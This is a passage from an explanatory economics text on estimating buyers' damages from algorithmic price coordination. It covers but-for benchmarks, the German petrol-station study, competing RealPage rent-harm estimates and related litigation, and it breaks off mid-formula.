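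The result has little bearing on ordinary pricing markets. Hartline and colleagues choose the game to suit the number of rounds, with payoff differences small enough to keep the second player undecided for half the rounds. They acknowledge that this construction is a worst case, and they cite proofs that common learners reach a Nash equilibrium in some first-price auctions and in price competition.

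In the running market, the choice between the two standards hardly matters. Repeatedly removing dominated prices leaves only prices within two steps of the Nash price, and a correlated equilibrium never includes a removed price. If prices move in steps of 0.01, sellers without swap regret will therefore charge between about 1.45 and 1.50. Using either end of that range as the benchmark, instead of the Nash price of 1.473, changes the harm at a price of 1.766 by roughly 0.02.

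The objection is stronger in markets where dominance rules out few prices or where sellers have private information. The set of correlated equilibria may be wide in these markets, and sellers could end up anywhere in it even if they compete as well as any program can. An analyst can use linear programming to find the correlated equilibria that are best and worst for buyers, which is fast for a modest number of sellers and prices, and then measure harm against both. If buyers are worse off than in the worst correlated equilibrium, at least one seller must have swap regret.

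## Estimating the but-for world from market data

A regret audit can show that a seller passed up profitable price cuts, but not how much extra buyers paid. Buyers who sue have to compare the price they paid with the price they would have paid if the agents hadn't cooperated. Nobody observed that second price, so the buyers' experts have to estimate it from market data.

### What damages law asks for

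In the European Union, anyone harmed by a breach of the competition rules has a right to compensation. The European Commission's *Quantifying Harm in Actions for Damages* (2011) was a draft guide to estimating that harm. The Commission published the final version in 2013, with minimal changes according to Wolters Kluwer's *Actions for damages*. The guide's central question is what would have happened without the infringement. Competition Policy International (2019), reporting on later Commission guidelines, says that a core component of harm is the difference between the claimant's actual position and its position in that hypothetical world.

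The but-for world removes only the infringement, so sellers keep any market power they would have had acting independently. If the infringement in the running example was the cooperation, the but-for price is 1.473, and buyers can't recover the margin included in that price. The pricing software also stays in the but-for world, unless using it was itself unlawful.

Harrington (2004), in *Post-Cartel Pricing During Litigation*, gives the standard US calculation for each period of a price-fixing cartel:

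damages = (P_c − P_bf) × D(P_c).

Here P_c is the cartel price, P_bf is the but-for price, and D(P_c) is the quantity sold at the cartel price. In the running example, the formula gives (1.766 − 1.473) × 0.836, or 0.245, while buyers' surplus fell by 0.263. The formula counts only purchases made at the cartel price, so it omits the 0.018 lost by people who would have bought at 1.473 but bought nothing at 1.766.

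A business that buys from a cartel may pass part of the overcharge on to its own customers. If a shop pays 6 more per unit and raises its own price by 4, its customers bear 4 of the 6 and the shop bears the other 2, plus the profit it loses on any customers who leave. The Commission's 2019 guidelines on this situation favor estimating both figures by comparison with real markets that the infringement didn't affect.

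### Three comparisons with real prices

Suppose some of a city's shops adopt pricing software, and their customers say the shops coordinate through it. Over a year, the adopters' average price rises from 100 to 112, and the other shops' average rises from 100 to 105.

A before-and-after comparison uses the adopters' own earlier price as the but-for price, so the estimated effect is 12. This assumes that nothing else would have changed the price. An analyst can relax that assumption with a regression that controls for costs and demand. If higher wholesale costs explain 3 points of the rise, the but-for price is 103 and the effect is 9. A regression covering both periods estimates the extra amount charged during the infringement, but it assumes that costs affect prices at the same rate in both. Using only data from before the infringement to predict later prices avoids this second assumption,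 but requires a long period of earlier data.

Comparison with a similar market uses prices elsewhere at the same time. If the other shops are the comparison, the effect is 112 − 105, or 7. This assumes that the two groups would have charged the same price without the infringement. Their prices started at the same level, which supports the assumption. If the other shops' prices had risen from 97 to 102, the same method would have given 10, but 3 of that would have been a price difference that existed before the infringement.

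Difference-in-differences removes any such permanent gap by comparing changes instead of levels:

(112 − 100) − (105 − 100) = 7.

The estimate is 7 whether the comparison group's prices started at 100 or at 97. The analyst has to assume that both groups' prices would have risen by the same amount without the software, and that the software didn't affect the comparison group.

The second of those assumptions often fails when the comparison shops are rivals. As adopters raise their prices, other shops lose less business by raising theirs. If 2 of their 5 points were a response to the adopters, only 3 points were a common trend, and the effect on adopters' prices is 9 points. The 2 points can be estimated using non-adopters too far away to compete with any adopter. If their prices rose by only 3 points, nearby shops were probably responding to the adopters.

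The 9 points are the effect of adopting the software, and some of that effect may have nothing to do with coordination. Suppose 3 points come from better demand forecasts, which let a shop charge more when customers are willing to pay more. If forecasting is lawful, it belongs in the but-for world, and the effect of coordination is the remaining 6 points.

| What the analyst assumes | But-for price for adopters | Estimated effect |
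|---|---|---|
| Prices would not have changed | 100 | 12 |
| Adopters would have followed the other shops | 105 | 7 |
| 2 of the other shops' 5 points were a response to adopters | 103 | 9 |
| 3 further points came from lawful forecasting | 106 | 6 |

The last step makes the strong assumption that the two effects are separate. If better forecasts also made it easier for the shops to coordinate, there may be no single correct way to divide the 9 points between the two effects. A calculation limited to adopters' sales also leaves out the other shops' 2-point response, which is a real loss to their customers even though those customers never dealt with an adopter.

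Rivals' responses can also matter when software lowers prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, an event study of online sellers, found that firms cut their prices by 16.93 per cent after starting to use repricing tools, while market prices fell by 9.67 per cent. If rivals responded by cutting their prices, a comparison between adopters and rivals would understate the fall. The study also reports that software companies have developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to try to get competitors to follow. Studies of newer pricing tools may therefore find price increases where studies of older tools found decreases.

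### Simulating the but-for price

Simulation replaces the comparison market with a model. The analyst estimates demand and costs, chooses a game that represents independent conduct, and solves it for the but-for price.

The cost estimate is often the weak point. When accounts don't show the cost of one more unit, analysts infer it from prices in a period they believe was competitive. In the running example, rearranging the equilibrium condition gives c = p − μ/(1 − q). If the shops charged 1.473 in that period and each served 47 per cent of potential buyers, the inferred cost is 1.00, the true value. But suppose the managers who set prices before the agents arrived were colluding and charged 1.65. Each shop then served 44.5 per cent, the inferred cost is 1.20, and the model returns 1.65 as the competitive price. Measured harm to buyers falls from 0.263 to 0.100. The model reproduces whatever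 price was used to infer the cost, so it can't test whether that price was competitive.

If its inputs are sound, a simulation can keep the same agents and remove only their cooperation. A market comparison usually can't isolate the effect of cooperation this way, because there may be no real market where similar agents compete.

### The German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, made the first empirical study of how pricing software affects competition. They used Germany's retail petrol market, where the software became widely available in 2017 and stations must report every price change almost immediately. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain the method in detail in an earlier draft, which covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

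Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from prices. For each station and each measure of pricing behavior, they tested every week for an abrupt change, or break, and kept the week with the strongest evidence of one. The measures in the draft were the number of price changes, their average size, and the time a station took to respond to a rival. The draft classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had breaks within four weeks of each other. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54.

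According to Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, the accepted version used four markers. It kept the number of price changes and the speed of response, dropped the average size, and added responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. About 20 per cent of stations qualified as adopters, compared with about 30 per cent in the draft. In both versions, most of the breaks came around the middle of 2017, when trade publications reported that the software was arriving.

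This is reasonable indirect evidence, but it can't show which program a station used or whether two neighbours used the same one. A trade magazine reported that software from the Danish company a2i Systems was available in Germany, but a2i told the researchers it had never been active there. The markers also become outdated quickly. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) reports that German stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day before a reform in 2026, so nine changes a day would no longer suggest advanced software.

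### Using brands to deal with selective adoption

A well-managed station might choose to buy the software and also earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects adoption but shouldn't otherwise affect the station's margin. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted. Brand headquarters can pay for equipment and training, and they are unlikely to base a national decision on conditions at one station. In the draft, a 10-percentage-point rise in that share raised a station's chance of adoption by about 6.5 points.

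For markets with two stations, the instruments combine the two brands' adoption shares. If 40 per cent of the first brand's other stations had adopted and 25 per cent of the second brand's had, the instrument for both stations adopting is 0.40 × 0.25, or 0.10. The instrument for exactly one adopting is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.45.

The way the study measures adoption creates a weakness in the instrument. If a brand changed its pricing policy nationally without buying any software, its stations might all show breaks at about the same time. The study would count them as adopters, the instrument would rise with them, and any effect of the new policy on margins would look like an effect of software. Two checks in the draft make this less worrying. Replacing the brand instrument with local broadband quality, which affects whether cloud software is usable, gave similar but somewhat larger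 estimates. A placebo instrument based on an unrelated brand's adoption showed no effect.

### What happened to margins

The study measures a station's margin as its price minus taxes and the regional wholesale price. In the draft, the average margin was 8.3 cents per litre, and adoption raised it by 0.8 cents, or about 9 per cent. Margins rose by 0.9 cents at stations with a competitor in the same postcode and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 cents at stations without one.

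The comparison with lone stations helps separate the effect of better forecasting from the effect of weaker competition. A station with no rivals can benefit from better forecasts but has nobody to coordinate with. Subtracting its gain from the other stations' gain leaves 0.6 cents, much as the worked example subtracted 3 from 9. But the standard error on that difference is about 0.5 cents, so these averages alone can't establish that competition weakened. Postcodes are also a rough way to define markets. About 94 per cent of all stations were within 5 kilometres of a competitor, so many stations counted as having no rivals had one just across a postcode boundary.

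The evidence from markets with two stations is stronger. The average margin didn't change significantly when only one station adopted, but it rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38 per cent, when both did. The pump price then rose by 4 cents, which adds €2 to a 50-litre fill. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in margin is wide, from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10 to 66 per cent. One reason may be that both stations adopted in few markets. Of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, 69 had one station adopt after the other, and in about 30 more both seemed to adopt in the same month.

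The published estimates are higher than those in the first draft, which Assad, Clark and colleagues wrote in 2020. Clark and Ershov report that margins rose by roughly 15 per cent on average after adoption, and by almost 40 per cent in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted. The draft's figures were 9 and 28 per cent. The abstract of the group's 2024 article confirms the pattern, reporting that margins rose only for stations that had competitors and, in these small markets, only when every station adopted. The estimates have changed a good deal as the methods changed, but they all show margins rising.

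The timing gives a clue to the cause. After both stations in a market adopted, the draft's estimate of the increase was 0.6 cents in the first six months, 1.2 cents in the next six, and 3.9 cents after that. Only the last is significant at the 5 per cent level. The delay fits programs that gradually learn to avoid price wars, as the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues did in simulations. If the programs had simply failed to learn how to compete, margins should have been high from the start and perhaps have fallen later. However, the 3.9-cent estimate depends on the earliest adopters because the data end about 18 months after the main wave of adoption.

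Once both stations had adopted, the chance that one would match the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no comparable change for price increases. The station that was usually more expensive undercut its rival on about 10 per cent of days in markets with no adopters, but almost never in markets where both had adopted.

Brown and MacKay's model of retailers that change prices at different speeds shows that faster pricing can raise prices without cooperation. But the model predicts higher prices when only one seller speeds up, and the draft found no significant change in the margins of stations when only their rival adopted pricing software. Tacit collusion is the more likely explanation, although the researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any software company or petrol brand.

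### The but-for world the study identifies

In the study's but-for world, the same two stations sell petrol in the same months, but neither has adopted the software. People or simpler rules set the prices. Everything else stays the same, including the price-reporting requirement and Shell's guarantee to match nearby stations' prices for its loyalty-card holders.

The study therefore measures the effect of removing the agents, not the effect of making them compete. If human pricing was already partly collusive, the full effect of cooperation would be larger than 38 per cent of the old margin. Two events before the data begin make it rash to assume that the baseline was the one-shot Nash price. Germany introduced price reporting in 2013 because its authorities were worried about high prices and tacit collusion, and other researchers found that Shell's guarantee quickly raised prices in 2015.

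Because the instrument is based on brands, the estimates apply mainly to stations that adopted the software because their brand did. An independent station that chose the software itself might have had a different result. The study also lacks sales data, so it can't convert higher margins into lost consumer surplus. It averages weekday prices from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. without weighting them by sales. Drivers who wait for a low price pay less than that average, and the harm to them could be smaller or larger than the average suggests.

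One station's software had no clear effect without the other's, so the 3.2 cents is the joint effect of both stations' software. Attributing all of it to each station would count buyers' loss twice.

### A clean period that was already affected

Before-and-after comparisons and difference-in-differences both need a period without the infringement. A cartel's official start date may be only the earliest date investigators can prove. In the worked example, suppose coordination began before the first data were recorded and had already raised the adopters' starting price from 96 to 100. If the later cost and forecasting effects were the same, the but-for price would be 102 instead of 106, and the overcharge would be 10 instead of 6.

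An analyst can check whether coordination began before its official start date by moving the assumed start date earlier. If the estimated harm keeps growing as the assumed date moves earlier, coordination may have begun before the official date. Price rises before that date with no matching change in costs also suggest this. A stable estimate is reassuring only if the data go back far enough, because a cartel that operated throughout the period covered would also produce stable results.

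### Prices that stay high after a cartel ends

When analysts have no collusion-free period from before the cartel to use as a benchmark, they may use prices from after its collapse. Harrington showed that this gives the former members a reason to keep prices up. Higher prices after the collapse raise the court's estimate of the but-for price, which reduces the damages they owe.

To gauge this incentive in the running market, suppose the two sellers charged 1.766 as a cartel, and the litigation then lasts as many rounds as the cartel did. The court takes the average of their prices during the litigation as the but-for price, and each seller pays the resulting overcharge on its own past sales. A seller that raises its price by 0.01 reduces the measured overcharge by 0.005, which saves it money on every unit it sold during the cartel. Ignoring discounting, each seller does best by charging about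 1.66 if the other does the same, even if they have no understanding with each other. The measured overcharge is then 0.105 instead of 0.293, and buyers recover only 36 per cent of what they should.

If the cartel had lasted one and a half times as long as the litigation, the sellers would charge about 1.75 and the estimated damages would almost disappear. This matches Harrington's general result that the longer a cartel lasted, the more severely damages are underestimated. He also found that the underestimate is worse in concentrated industries. In this example, each of the two sellers moves the average price by half of its own increase, while in a market of ten sellers each would move it by only a tenth.

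Erutku (2012), in *Testing post-cartel pricing during litigation*, found some support for the theory in a Quebec petrol cartel. The telltale sign is that the price falls when the case is settled rather than when the cartel breaks up. A large gap between an estimate based on earlier prices and one based on later prices is another warning, though a change in costs could also produce it.

Prices can also stay off the competitive path even when nobody is trying to influence a court. CCLE (2026), a research centre at Stellenbosch University, describes a model by Thomas Fagart and Willem Boshoff of cartels that restrict capacity. Factories built or not built during the cartel still affect supply after it ends, so the market may settle permanently on a different path. In such industries, the analyst needs to compare actual capacity with what independent firms would have built. Waiting for the litigation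 to finish won't provide a period free of the cartel's effects.

### Adopters who differ from other sellers

Suppose the worked example's adopters were mostly in districts where incomes were rising, and would have raised prices by 4 points more than other shops anyway. The effect of the software would then be 5 points instead of 9. This difference in trends often shows in the data before adoption, because the adopters' prices will already have started rising faster than other shops' prices. An analyst can also pretend that adoption happened a year earlier and repeat the calculation. If it finds an effect at the false date, something other than the software is probably responsible.

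Selection can also hide an increase. The German adopters were in denser areas and faced more competition. An ordinary regression showed almost no effect of adoption on their margins, while the estimate using the brand instrument was a 9 per cent increase. Tougher local competition could explain the gap. So could misclassification of adopters and non-adopters, which would pull the ordinary estimate towards zero. The estimated average effect therefore depends heavily on the instrument, so doubts about brand-wide pricing policies matter more than they would if the two methods had agreed.

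### Comparison markets that use the same software

Using a market in another city as the comparison avoids the problem of rivals responding to each other, but sellers there may have bought the same program. Suppose half the shops in the comparison city secretly use it and raise their prices by 12, while the rest raise theirs by 3. The average increase there is 7.5, so difference-in-differences estimates the effect as 12 − 7.5 = 4.5 instead of 9. If every shop there used the program, the estimate would be zero however much the program had raised prices. Estimates for rental software can have the same error.

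Sellers' decisions can also move together because they share a vendor. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies batteries that trade in electricity markets using bidding software from outside companies. Bids in a region moved more closely together when fewer providers controlled more of the region's capacity. This means two sellers with the same provider are poor substitutes for independent observations, though it doesn't prove collusion.

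The best protection against a contaminated comparison group is a record of which vendor each seller uses. An analyst can then drop comparison sellers who use the suspect program and see whether the estimate rises. If there is no such record, the analyst can check whether prices in the supposedly unaffected market change at the same moments as those in the affected one, after allowing for shared costs. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of pricing software at petrol stations, partly because one can't tell from the German data whether margins rose because stations used the same program or because different programs learned to coordinate.

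## How the choice of but-for world changes the estimate for rental software

Researchers have better records of software use for American apartments than for German petrol stations. Nearly all the landlords with pricing software bought it from the same company, RealPage. Estimates of how much coordination through that software added to rents range from almost nothing to $70 a month per apartment. They differ partly because each but-for world removes something different, and partly because researchers make different assumptions about where renters go when a rent rises.

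### What the software does

RealPage offered the program YieldStar and bought the main competing program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in December 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) describes what is publicly known about YieldStar. It forecasts supply and demand for a building, estimates how sensitive renters are to price, partly from other landlords' pooled rent data, and recommends a rent for each type of apartment and length of lease. Managers can change or ignore the recommendation but reportedly accept it 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

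A program like this could raise rents in three ways. With better forecasting, a landlord learns sooner that demand has risen. Pooled private data let landlords set rents with knowledge of the market they would otherwise lack, even if each still pursues only its own profit. The program could also coordinate its clients by recommending the rents that earn the most for all of them together. RealPage hasn't published enough about its calculations for outsiders to tell whether its program does this. A but-for world can remove all three effects, only the last two, or only coordination.

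### How adopters' rents moved

Calder-Wang and Kim collected adoption dates for pricing software by hand from conference surveys, press releases and social media. They matched these dates to yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. In 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, and a quarter of the buildings, with 34 per cent of the apartments, used the software.

A difference-in-differences comparison with similar buildings in the same city shows that adopters charged about 4 per cent less than non-adopters in 2009, during the recession, and about 3 per cent more in 2015. Landlords who were only coordinating would have kept rents up in 2009, so the lower rents are good evidence that the software responds faster to demand. If the but-for world has no software, the estimated harm for 2009 is negative, because adopters' tenants would have paid more. The result for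 2015 is ambiguous because both better forecasting and coordination raise rents in a boom.

Comparing neighborhoods gives a better clue to whether the software coordinates rents or only improves forecasting. Where YieldStar's share of apartments was 50 percentage points higher, buildings using it charged about 2 per cent more and had occupancy about 2 percentage points lower. The pattern for LRO was similar and somewhat stronger. If the software only improved forecasting, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more landlords adopt it. Higher rents with lower occupancy fit coordination, but they would also appear if adoption happened to be highest where buildings cost more to run.

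### Testing competition against joint pricing

To separate costs from coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated a model in which renters in ten cities choose apartments by rent, number of bedrooms, and the building's age and class. Renters' tastes vary with their income, age and household size. In the model, a building that raises its rent by 1 per cent loses about 3.3 per cent of its renters. On average, 79 per cent of the renters who leave a building move to housing outside the data set, and the rest move to another building in it.

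The model gives two markups for each building, one if the owner maximised only their own profit and one if all users of the same program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's cost. The pairwise test compares how believable the two sets of costs are.

For example, suppose two similar buildings both use YieldStar. The first has many other YieldStar buildings nearby and charges $1,800, while the second has none nearby and charges $1,750. If the own-profit markup is $550 for both, their costs must be $1,250 and $1,200, but having other YieldStar users nearby probably wouldn't add $50 to a building's costs. If users price jointly, the first building's markup might be $600, which would make both buildings' costs $1,200, so the test favors joint pricing. In the real data, the test uses measures of how closely a building's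 rivals resemble it, which should affect its markup but not its costs.

For 2009 to 2017, the test favored joint pricing both among YieldStar users and among LRO users. The paper's text gives test statistics of 2.93 for YieldStar and 2.67 for LRO, while its results table gives 2.82 and 2.21. All four are above 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

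This is the strongest evidence of coordination in the rental market, but the test only shows which of two explanations fits better. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that the same rents could result from instructions in the software, from programs that learned to coordinate, or from poor estimates of demand. Baek and colleagues used this study's demand model for their Boston simulation, in which poor demand estimates raised rents. If such estimates also raised the actual rents, a but-for world without "coordination" is one where landlords estimate demand correctly.

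### Why the same study gives both $25 and $53

The February 2026 paper puts the effect of coordination in 2019 at $24.9 a month per apartment, while Calder-Wang and Kim's slides from the same month give $53. The paper's detailed results explain the difference. The lower figure is the effect if YieldStar users coordinated with each other and LRO users did the same, but the two groups competed. The higher one, $53.1 before rounding, is the effect if all RealPage's clients acted as a single group after the acquisition. The slides present $53 as the main result without stating this assumption.

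Combining the groups roughly doubles the effect because of where renters go. Like the single owner of both products in the running market, a landlord that counts the profits of its program's other users recovers the margin on renters who move to their buildings. Let D be the share of departing renters who do this. Then

joint markup = own-profit markup ÷ (1 − D).

The average rent in 2019 was $1,798, and an elasticity of −3.26 implies an own-profit markup of about $552. Suppose each program covers 16 per cent of the apartments in the data set. Since 21 per cent of departing renters stay within the data set, D is 0.21 × 0.16, or 0.034, and coordination adds about $19. If the users of both programs all coordinate with one another, D doubles to 0.067 and coordination adds about $40. The full model gives higher figures, partly because adopters cluster in certain areas, but the ratio between the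 two is about the same.

The evidence favors $25 a month for 2019. RealPage has said the two programs had no access to each other's databases. For 2018 and 2019, the test couldn't distinguish full coordination among all clients from competition, but it favored weaker forms of coordination over competition, so the true figure could lie in between. Across the 4.2 million apartments that use the software, $24.9 a month comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper's total is $1.5 billion.

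### The Council of Economic Advisers' $70

In December 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) estimated that coordination cost renters in buildings using the software $70 a month, or 4 per cent of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The CEA said it aimed to isolate coordination from the software's other effects. The $25 estimate is the one to compare with the CEA's $70, because both treat YieldStar and LRO users as separate groups.

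The CEA's technical appendix starts from two elasticities in a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper: −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all apartments together. If a program's users have a share s of the apartments, the method can be written as

- group elasticity = (1 − s) × (−4.79) + s × (−1.93)
- cost = actual rent × (1 + 1 ÷ group elasticity)
- independent rent = cost ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 4.79).

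The estimated harm is the actual rent minus the independent rent. For a program with 20 per cent of apartments and a rent of $1,750, the group elasticity is −4.22, the cost is $1,335 and the independent rent is $1,687. Coordination therefore costs each renter about $63 a month. (The actual calculation averages the two programs' elasticities when it works out costs.)

The 2026 version of the paper has different elasticities, −3.26 and −1.30. Putting those into the same formula raises the answer from $63 to $106, which widens the gap with $25.

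Much of the gap comes from D. If every building raised its rent, moves between buildings would largely cancel out, and buildings would lose only the renters who left apartments altogether. The ratio of the CEA's two elasticities, 1.93 ÷ 4.79, implies that 40 per cent of the renters who leave a building also leave the apartment market, and the other 60 per cent move to another building. With a fifth of apartments using the program, D is about 0.12. Replacing the 60 per cent with Calder-Wang and Kim's 21 per cent would make D about 0.04.

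But their two new elasticities also imply 60 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with 21 per cent unless they calculated the averages on different bases. Anyone relying on either dollar figure should find out why the percentages differ, because the answer could change the estimate severalfold.

The CEA also assumes that current rents reflect coordination and that landlords would otherwise compete. It acknowledges in its appendix that the cost shouldn't be attributed to the software if landlords would have coordinated without it.

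### When landlords may share information

Landlords who pool data but set rents independently might still charge more than landlords who know only their own buildings. Any such increase counts as harm only if landlords in the but-for world don't share data.

A small example separates the two effects. Two landlords have no costs, and each lets a quantity equal to θ − (its own rent) + half its rival's rent. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0.8 (a weak year) or 1.2 (a strong year).

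| What landlords know and do | Rent in a weak year | Rent in a strong year | Average renters' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know only average demand, compete | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.969 |
| Know demand each year, compete | 0.533 | 0.800 | 0.924 |
| Know demand each year, maximise joint profit | 0.800 | 1.200 | 0.520 |

If the landlords learned to forecast demand by pooling data and then coordinated, renters lost 0.449 in total. Against a benchmark that allows pooling, the harm from coordination is 0.404. The remaining 0.044 is the effect of information alone. Renters lose from the landlords' better information even though the average listed rent stays the same, because more of them rent in strong years, when rents are high.

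*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (January 2026), proposes Bayes correlated equilibrium as a benchmark for this problem. It extends the correlated equilibrium behind swap regret to sellers who may have private information. It covers every outcome that could arise if each landlord maximised its own profit in a single period, whatever the landlords knew and however they shared it. The analyst then works out which costs could explain the actual rents under at least one such information arrangement. If all of those costs are implausible, shared information can't explain the rents, and landlords must have had some other reason not to undercut each other, such as fear of later punishment.

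The abstract gives no dollar estimate. The approach deliberately favors landlords by allowing them any information that could explain their rents without coordination. If no such information could explain the rents, that would be strong evidence of coordination, but finding an explanation wouldn't show that the rents were competitive.

Pooled data, like better forecasting, belong in the but-for world only if the pooling was lawful. If the complaint is about the pooling itself, a benchmark that includes the pooled data would understate the harm.

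### When buildings are nearly full

Another objection is that coordination can add little to apartment rents. Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that a landlord whose rivals have no vacancies already charges a high rent when it sets rents independently, because those rivals can't take its tenants. Average US occupancy was 94.3 per cent in February 2026.

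In the running example market, full coordination adds 0.452 to the one-shot Nash price when sellers have no capacity limits. With the capacity limit used earlier, sellers acting independently have no reason to charge less than 1.766, so coordination can add at most 0.159.

The underlying model, in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026), compares three cases: landlords who know only their own occupancy, landlords who know everyone's, and landlords who maximise joint profit. In that model, sharing occupancy data lowers rents because landlords compete harder when they can see that a rival has empty apartments. Sharing data has the opposite effect in the example above, so an analyst can't assume that removing shared data from the but-for world would lower the but-for rent.

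Doane and colleagues also offer an innocent reason for leaving apartments empty: a better-paying tenant may arrive next month. They argue that better forecasts make waiting less worthwhile, so software should raise occupancy and lower rents. But the rental data show the opposite for the boom years of 2012 to 2017, when adopters' occupancy was about half a percentage point or more below that of comparable non-adopters. This suggests that something else outweighed the forecasting effect, though it doesn't refute the argument about capacity. Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

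Doane and colleagues suggest that fixed capacity explains the small effect that Calder-Wang and Kim found, about 1.5 per cent of rent. A simpler explanation is that, in Calder-Wang and Kim's demand model, few departing renters move to a building that uses the same program.

Limited capacity weakens Calder-Wang and Kim's claim that $25 is probably a lower bound. They reason that without coordination, non-adopters would also charge less, which would bring rents down further. But in their model, the cost of renting out one more apartment rises as a building approaches full occupancy. Lower rents would fill more apartments and raise that cost, so rents might fall by less than the estimated change in markup.

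### What each estimate removes

| Estimate | What it removes | What it leaves in place | Effect of the removed factor on monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, adopters against non-adopters | One building's software | Other buildings' software and rents | About −4% in 2009, +3% in 2015 |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, paper | Coordination among users of the same program | Software, forecasting and pooled data; non-adopters' rents | $25, or 1.4%, in 2019 |
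| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides | Coordination among all RealPage clients, assumed to exist | The same | $53, or 3.0%, in 2019 |
| CEA | Coordination among users of the same program | The same | $70, or 4%, in 2023 |
| Calder-Wang and colleagues | Coordination that no sharing of information can explain | Software and any shared information | No dollar estimate |
| Doane and colleagues | Joint pricing | Fixed capacity and uncertain demand | Probably small, no dollar estimate |

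None of the dollar figures gives the full effect of adopting the software. Calder-Wang and Kim try to estimate it for Seattle by adding the effect of faster responses to the effect of coordination. They estimate that non-adopters' markups were 49 per cent above the most profitable level in 2009–2011 and 29 per cent below it in 2016–2019, because these landlords were slow to change their rents. In Seattle, the software therefore lowered adopters' rents overall in 2009 and raised them in 2019. In a but-for world without software, landlords' slowness benefits renters in a boom and harms them in a recession.

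### What the courts and new laws require

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements, according to a filing of October 15, 2026. The court could decide whether the terms were fair and adequate without choosing a but-for rent. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

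The size of the settlement fund is a poor guide to harm. The settlements cover October 2018 to November 2025. If renters of 4.2 million apartments lost $25 a month throughout that period, the fund is about 4 per cent of their losses. If losses were $3.8 billion a year, as the CEA estimated, it is a little over 1 per cent. Losses may not have run at either rate for all seven years, and a settlement also reflects each side's chances of losing.

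A trial in the RealPage case would probably have needed a benchmark. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court applied the rule of reason, which requires claimants to show that an arrangement harmed competition. Another court took a different approach in a similar case. Where courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself, claimants can establish a violation without proving higher rents, but they still need a but-for rent to calculate damages. The National Apartment Association (2026) and other landlord groups have asked federal agencies to recognise the rule of reason as the standard for pricing software.

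The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, proposed in November 2025, regulates conduct and needs no estimate of harm. RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data when the software is running and remove features that limit rent cuts. A group of states argues that the federal deal doesn't end their own lawsuit in North Carolina (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the Tennessee litigation, a judge ruled in July 2026 that five attorneys general can seek fines and injunctions, but that the private settlements bar claims on behalf of residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). Those five can therefore proceed without calculating what each renter lost.

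California's AB 325, which amends the state's main antitrust law, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. It prohibits using pricing software that several competitors use as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing others to adopt the software's recommended prices. Proving coercion doesn't require a but-for price. Some claims about agreements may still require evidence of harm to competition, and claims for damages need an estimate of the loss.

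New York's law goes further by banning landlords from using software that coordinates rents, whether or not rents rise, so it has no harm benchmark. In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of part of the law, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that it restricts protected speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state asked the judge to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that in late October the company was urging the court to keep the injunction. Estimates of harm could still matter in that case if the state has to show that the ban addresses a real problem.

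## Counting effects that unfold over time

The rental estimates give renters' losses in a particular year, and the figures for the running market mostly give buyers' losses in a single round. A snapshot like this can be accurate for its date and still give the wrong size, or even the wrong sign, for the harm as a whole. High prices may attract new sellers, programs may take years to learn, and demand rises and falls. To take account of this, the analyst compares two whole paths:

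harm = Σ δ^t × [W_t(benchmark) − W_t(observed)], for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Here W_t is outsiders' welfare in round t, and δ is the analyst's discount factor, which can differ from the one a pricing program uses. If buyers lose the same amount every round forever, their total discounted loss is that amount divided by 1 − δ. With δ = 0.95, a permanent loss of 0.263 per round adds up to 5.26.

### When high prices attract a new seller

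Suppose the two agents in the running market charge 1.766, and their profits attract a third seller that would have stayed out if they had charged 1.473. Its product has the same quality and cost as theirs. After it enters, the agents stop cooperating, and all three sellers charge the one-shot Nash price. The condition p − c = μ/(1 − q) still applies, but each seller's share q is now smaller, so the price falls to about 1.370. Consumer surplus rises to 0.911.

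The benchmark is two sellers charging 1.473 forever, with a consumer surplus of 0.715. Buyers therefore lose 0.263 per round before entry and gain 0.196 per round after it. If the third seller enters after T rounds, then

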